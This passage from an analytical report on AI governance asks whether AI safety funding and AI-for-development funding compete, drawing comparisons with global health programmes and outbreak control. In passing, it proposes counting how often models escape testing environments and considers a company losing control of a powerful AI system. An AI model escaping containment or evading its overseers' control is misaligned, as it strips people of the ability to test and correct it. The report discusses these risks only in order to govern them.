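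| Technical safety research | About $50m | Early 2025 | Two foundations' calls for proposals, not all philanthropy | The funders |
| Global Fund for AI | $1bn to $3bn | Proposed July 2025 | Target for basic capacity in poorer countries; no public pledges | United Nations |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1bn a year for ten years | October 2026 | Target for public and private money, some of it existing | UNDP |
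| AI in African clinics | $50m | January 2026 | Money, technology and technical help from the Gates Foundation and OpenAI | The funders |

The figures for development are much larger than those for safety, but most of them are targets. The British institute's share of the safety money is in a government budget.

### Whether the money comes from the same places

Governments mostly fund AI safety and AI for development through different ministries. The British institute's budget is part of the science ministry's research spending. Canada's institute belongs to the innovation ministry, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026). Development funding for AI in Africa comes largely from aid budgets. The AI for Development programme, for example, began in 2023 as an £80 million collaboration between Britain's foreign ministry, Canada's development research agency and other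 funders.

Accounting rules help keep AI safety spending separate from development aid. Donor governments can count spending as aid only if its main purpose is to help developing countries, so Britain couldn't report the cost of its own model testing as aid. But the separation is incomplete, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also manages some aid money for research, and every ministry depends on the same treasury.

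Treasuries do move money from aid to security. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence, a reduction of roughly £6 billion a year. AI projects in Africa may well lose money as a result, but redirecting the AI Security Institute's annual budget to aid would replace only about 1% of the cut.

Foundations and companies are more likely to face a direct choice. Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and global health, so a grant for one could come at the expense of the other, though the choice would more often be between safety and medicines than between safety and AI for poorer countries. Companies also give to both causes. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are paying for AI in African clinics, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in free use of their models for Britain's new biosecurity laboratory.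 Guterres's fund would also ask foundations and technology companies for money. A company could use a recent gift to one cause as an excuse to refuse the other, but these examples don't show that any company has done so.

Few funds support both AI safety and development, and their records show little about how they would divide money between the two. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security receives support from AI for Development, so aid money already pays for safety research, mostly on everyday harms. In November 2024, months before it closed, USAID set aside $3.8 million for safe AI in its partner countries. Members of the network of AI safety institutes and their partners announced this as part of a package of more than $11 million, mainly for research on AI-generated content.

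The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, made a much larger commitment in October 2025, when it promised $25 billion for health and for technical work on "AI resilience", meaning protection against AI risks. It gave no timetable and did not say how it would divide the money between the two. Health research is also a different goal from giving poorer countries the means to build and govern AI.

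A joint fund could make AI safety and development compete for money, which they mostly don't do now. If donors put $100 million into one fund, each dollar spent on testing models would be a dollar less for computing power. Since governments put capacity-building first, a board strongly influenced by recipients would probably give safety the smaller share. The main reason to accept this would be if a combined fund raised more in total than two separate ones. Otherwise, donors could avoid the problem by setting a fixed share for each purpose in advance, but that would in effect create two separate funds.

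### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns

Attention may be a different matter, since a newspaper or a minister can neglect a subject without moving any money. Critics of the focus on human extinction have long argued that it distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

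Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

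The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In all groups of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

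One result pointed toward distraction. In the second experiment, the warnings lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the study as having disproved the distraction claim, which is too strong given the mixed results.

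The experiments also can't show how budgets or news coverage respond. Participants could give every risk ten out of ten, but a minister with £60 million has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi decided what each group read, so they could not observe whether an editor who runs a story on extinction drops one on biased hiring software. They measured opinions once, after participants read a few headlines, in two rich countries. They asked about harms from AI but not access to it, so the study doesn't show whether warnings of catastrophe make people less willing to pay for computing power in Malawi.

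Campaigners have to choose between messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several on 1,063 people and found that warnings of existential risk mobilised them least and messages about jobs and children mobilised them most. Groups that want action on catastrophic risk therefore have a reason to talk about everyday harms. Doing so could bring more supporters to both causes, or it could lead politicians to believe that voters mainly want protection for children.

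Governments' attention to AI has grown so fast that safety and development may both have gained. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 delegations raised AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, and that control and equitable access were both prominent. Days earlier, Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats. Growth in total health aid similarly softened the effect of HIV's rising share on other health programs. But attention to AI could stop growing, and safety and development would then have to compete for it.

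Officials in small governments have limited time. A ministry with one AI adviser can't send that person to a meeting on testing frontier models and a meeting on data centres in the same week. A regional safety institute would also recruit from the same few engineers as a hospital or a national AI centre, and might pay more. In the poorest countries, this shortage of people may matter sooner than a shortage of money, and new funds would make it worse unless they paid to train more specialists than they hired.

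## Where the comparison with health programmes holds and where it fails

A ministry with one AI adviser is in much the same position as a clinic with one nurse. According to *Rethinking global health financing*, competing disease programmes in many poorer countries place conflicting demands on health workers, and each programme requires its own reports. *The unintended consequences of vertical health programs on health systems* (2026) notes that even programmes that control a disease well can weaken a fragile health system.

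### Staff, donors and simple goals

*The Health Impact of Investments in Vertical Programs* simulates health care in Malawi from 2025 to 2035 under three plans: more money for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, more money for staff and supplies across all services, or both. General investment brought large benefits, especially against conditions other than those three diseases. The disease programmes added further gains, but weaknesses in the wider system limited those gains. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how clinics work, but it supports the diagonal approach in health.

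The comparison with health programmes supports the middle position on AI only where safety work happens inside poorer countries, since testing a frontier model in London doesn't take an engineer away from a hospital in Malawi.

Rich funders also set the priorities in both fields. *Rethinking global health financing* finds that donors, many of them based in the Global North, often choose health priorities according to their own interests and convictions, and that governments eager for money may change their plans to match. In AI, the countries with safety institutes decide what to test, while governments in the consultations before Geneva ranked capacity-building first. This supports bundling as a way to give poorer countries a say, but it is a weaker argument for a joint fund, which donors could also dominate.

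Funders can also attach conditions that have little to do with the disease. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that 35 countries had signed health agreements with the United States under its new strategy by September 2026. Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused, mainly because the United States wanted sensitive health data. Ghana's deal would have run for five years but required 25 years of citizens' health records, according to *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026). Zimbabwe's spokesman complained that his country would have had to share biological resources and data with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines, much as Indonesia had complained about flu samples. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency that published the article by You, Gao and Xu, has reason to criticise American aid, but Cullinan's independent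 account also identifies data as the main obstacle.

Most governments signed, so conditions don't usually drive countries away. But many of them relied on American money to keep patients alive, and few would rely as heavily on free cloud computing. The refusals are a warning about trading benefits for monitoring, as one version of the middle position does. Governments will probably accept monitoring more readily if they get safety information in return.

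Narrow goals attract money because donors can easily state them and check whether they have met them. *Assessing the health benefits of development interventions* calls vertical programmes easier to fund, deliver and evaluate. *Collapsing the Vertical–Horizontal Divide* found that competition for money and recognition pushed the maternal health experts it studied toward such programmes, even though they nominally supported integrated services. Elisabeth Paul and co-authors, criticising a *Lancet* commission's plan to concentrate on 15 priority conditions, argue that the disease-by-disease approach survives because countable results suit politicians, not because it works better.

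This supports the stand-alone position on fundraising, though it doesn't show that narrow goals are better goals. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget, while the proposed Global Fund for AI has no public pledges. But campaign messages about existential risk mobilised people least in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, so a goal that persuades a finance ministry may not persuade voters.

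Health campaigners have suggested a compromise that could suit AI. Results UK's *the case for consolidating some donor activities* (2026) proposes keeping the separate grants that Gavi and the Global Fund make for vaccines and diseases, but merging their overlapping work on health systems. Similarly, a safety fund and a development fund could keep their own goals and share one programme for training evaluators and regulators.

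### Restraining firms and finding a shared system

A disease programme succeeds when patients get treatment, so it needs staff and supplies wherever the patients live. A safety regime mainly has to stop a few companies in a few countries from building or releasing something dangerous. Weak institutions in Malawi would stop an HIV programme there from working but wouldn't stop California from enforcing its law on frontier developers. This difference strongly favours the stand-alone position, at least until a dangerous model becomes public and nearly every country has to help prevent its misuse.

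Health programmes also usually offer treatment that patients want, while AI governance would restrain companies that often have reason to resist. The closest health precedent for that problem may be tobacco control, and the World Internet Conference includes WHO's tobacco treaty among its models for AI governance. More than 180 parties have joined the treaty. The United States signed but never ratified it, but other countries could still restrict the cigarettes sold in their own shops. They have no equivalent protection against a pandemic that someone engineers with an AI model built abroad, so the United States staying out would do more damage to an AI treaty.

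The diagonal approach works in health because there is a shared system of staff, buildings and supplies to strengthen. The AI counterpart is much less clear. One candidate is digital public goods, meaning software, data and models that anyone can use and adapt. Interviewees in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) agreed that governance of such systems should combine international coordination with national tailoring, but those from richer and poorer countries disagreed about how.

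Most of these goods would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Trained evaluators, regulators and teams that repair hacked networks are better candidates, but they form a smaller and less complete system than a network of clinics. They would also be of little use to a university that needs computing power. The middle position is therefore weaker for AI than for health, though it still makes sense for specific activities such as cyber defence.

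### Trials, costs and disasters that don't happen

Gold (2025), in *Vertical dominance*, argues that donors' reliance on cost-effectiveness analyses favours programmes aimed at one disease. The analyses often draw on randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance, because researchers consider them the best way to establish cause. Targeted programmes are much easier to randomise than general services, so they dominate the analyses. As a result, these donors give too little to general services that could be highly cost-effective.

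An example with invented numbers shows part of the difficulty. Researchers can test a pill by randomising 10,000 people individually, but to test a new way of supplying clinics, they might have to randomise ten whole districts of 1,000 people each. People in the same district tend to have similar health because they share a hospital, roads and weather. If just 1% of the variation in health lies between districts, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, so the 10,000 people give about as much information as 910 would in the pill trial. A reform of the health ministry is even harder to test, because each country has only one ministry.

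Gold wants better ways to evaluate general services. Some methods already exist, including simulations and the household surveys researchers used to study PEPFAR. But *System-Wide Investments Enhance HIV, TB and Malaria Control in Malawi* notes that general investments remain hard to evaluate because their benefits pass through many parts of health care.

Nick Laing (2025) is more optimistic in *The Best Health Systems Strengthening Interventions barely qualify as HSS*, a reply to a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Laing argues that almost all work on health systems can and should be measured, and adds that the report's best options focus directly on health workers and barely qualify as system strengthening. Those options may be the best use of money, or they may score well because they most resemble the targeted programmes that researchers already know how to measure.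 General services could be undervalued for the reason Gold gives, but that doesn't show that any particular one is good value.

For rare catastrophes, the bias may instead run against the narrow programme, which in this case is the safety regime. Researchers can randomise schools to receive an AI tutor or clinics to receive a diagnostic chatbot, but they cannot assign safety regimes to countries at random and then count engineered pandemics. If one board judged all AI spending by trial results, it could have evidence for the tutor and the chatbot but would have none for the safety regime.

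Years without a disaster would add little evidence that a regime works. Suppose a working regime cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, and a minister starts with even odds that the regime works. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 95% if it works and 90% if it doesn't, so after ten such years the minister should be only about 51% confident that it works.

The reversal is incomplete, however. Funders who rely on trials would favour a chatbot over a safety regime, but also over training regulators or strengthening courts, which the development and equity agenda needs. Funders who accept estimates instead could favour safety too much. If a regime costs $100 million a year and a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, cutting the yearly risk by half a percentage point averts 50,000 expected deaths a year, at $2,000 each. If the regime cuts the risk by only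 a hundredth as much, the cost is $200,000 each. Nobody can measure which figure is right, so supporters and opponents can each choose one that suits them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments will neglect unprecedented dangers if they demand strong evidence before regulating AI. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. The paper argues that demanding strong evidence also leads governments to neglect harms that are difficult to study, such as subtle bias, or social divisions in India that Western researchers tend to miss. Its argument therefore supports Orembo's concerns about deployment as well as fears of catastrophe.

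One proposal is that regulators begin by making companies help produce evidence about risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts evidence that doesn't depend on a disaster having happened, including simulations, stress tests and historical experience. An inspectorate could count how often models escape testing environments or help testers with dangerous tasks. These counts would show whether the danger was growing, but not how many catastrophes the regime had prevented. Until better measures exist, there is a good case for keeping safety money out of any budget that ranks projects by proven benefits, which favours at least a separate fund.

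### How long a safety regime has

People die when health programmes are delayed, but a country that builds good clinics ten years late still benefits from them every year afterwards. A safety regime may come too late to help. If a company lost control of a very powerful AI system, regulators who finished their training a year later might be of little use. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that AI capabilities advance faster than the evidence of their effects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* stresses the importance of acting early, while developers are still making basic design choices.

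Urgency favours a small pact that can start soon, while Guterres's fund would need years to build even basic capacity in the poorest countries. But nobody knows how much time there is, and a regime that stops one dangerous model will have to deal with the next. Malaria came back in places where surveillance lapsed after a successful campaign. Urgency is a good reason to restrain the leading developers first, but the regime would still need trained staff and reliable funding to last.

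### Outbreak control as the closer parallel

Vertical and horizontal health programmes mostly deal with diseases that people already have. In a 2010 article, the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff called this work "humanitarian biomedicine" and distinguished it from "global health security", which tries to guard against outbreaks that haven't happened yet. He restates the distinction in *Further reflections on “Two Regimes of Global Health”*, a post on the website of the journal *Humanity*. The table adds details from *Global health governance responds to COVID-19* (2023).

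| | Global health security | Humanitarian medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Possible outbreaks that could disrupt vital systems | Present disease where health services are poor |
| Typical organisations | National health agencies, WHO | Charities such as Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), foundations |
| Methods | Surveillance, investigation, containment | Direct treatment across borders |
| Characteristic failure | Loss of credibility when an outbreak is milder than feared | Neglect returns when donors move to the next emergency |

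A safety regime has much more in common with global health security. Both prepare for events that may never happen, and both depend on early warnings. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends that AI governance learn from WHO's outbreak reporting, source tracing and emergency response.

An AI treaty that listed particular dangerous abilities could go out of date, as the International Health Regulations did. Under this treaty, governments report disease outbreaks to WHO, but the old rules required reports only of cholera, yellow fever and plague. After SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread in 2003, governments revised the treaty to cover emerging diseases more flexibly.

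In Lakoff's account of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, wealthy countries had stockpiled drugs and arranged vaccine contracts for a deadlier bird flu, then used them against swine flu. Critics asked why governments had spent billions of euros on a fairly mild disease. Lakoff thinks officials had to act prudently once the system was in place. He adds that if the disease had been as deadly as people feared, it would have exposed how few countries the preparations covered. AI regulators could likewise be accused of exaggeration if a catastrophe they warn about doesn't happen, and if it does, their preparations could leave most countries unprotected.

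Even if health security is the closer parallel, it may not be a good model. "Security" in this field usually means national security, according to *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018). *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* (Calain and Abu Sa'Da, 2015) argues that this focus led donors to sideline health systems. It says the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa drew adequate help only once other countries realised it could reach them. The United States then sent about 3,000 military personnel to Liberia.

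Calain and Abu Sa’Da also describe the damage to trust. In 2011 the CIA hired a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as part of its search for Osama bin Laden, and health experts condemned this for undermining polio vaccination. Calain and Abu Sa’Da both work for MSF and write from a humanitarian perspective, but a similar loss of trust is plausible with AI. Governments may refuse to report incidents if they think rivals will use the reports for intelligence or commercial advantage.

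Lakoff's two categories also overlap in practice. *Global health governance responds to COVID-19* examines 486 public documents from the pandemic's first two years. As Lakoff's distinction predicts, the CDC, the American public health agency, mostly wrote about protecting Americans, and MSF about vulnerable people's access to care. But WHO addressed both concerns, and increasingly emphasised fair access after the first phase of the outbreak. These documents are official statements, so they are a limited guide to what the organisations did. *Global Health Governance and the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a review of earlier research, concludes that Covid-19 showed the limits of relying on either approach alone.

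Health security also faces the dispute over vertical and horizontal funding, because the person who notices the first unusual case is often a nurse in an ordinary clinic. When donors set up the Pandemic Fund, the Center for Global Development warned in a post that HIV, tuberculosis and malaria could overshadow pandemic preparation if the Global Fund ran it. It also argued that governments themselves should pay running costs such as staff. The comparison therefore still gives the middle position some support, since incident reports on AI will also depend on hospitals, banks and regulators that can recognise something unusual.

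One difference favours those who want to tie the governance of catastrophic AI risk to development and equity. Health security has largely meant rich countries watching for outbreaks that they expect to begin in poorer ones. With frontier AI, the danger is more likely to begin in the United States or China. A country such as Kenya would need prompt reports from them, just as the United States has wanted prompt reports from countries with outbreaks.
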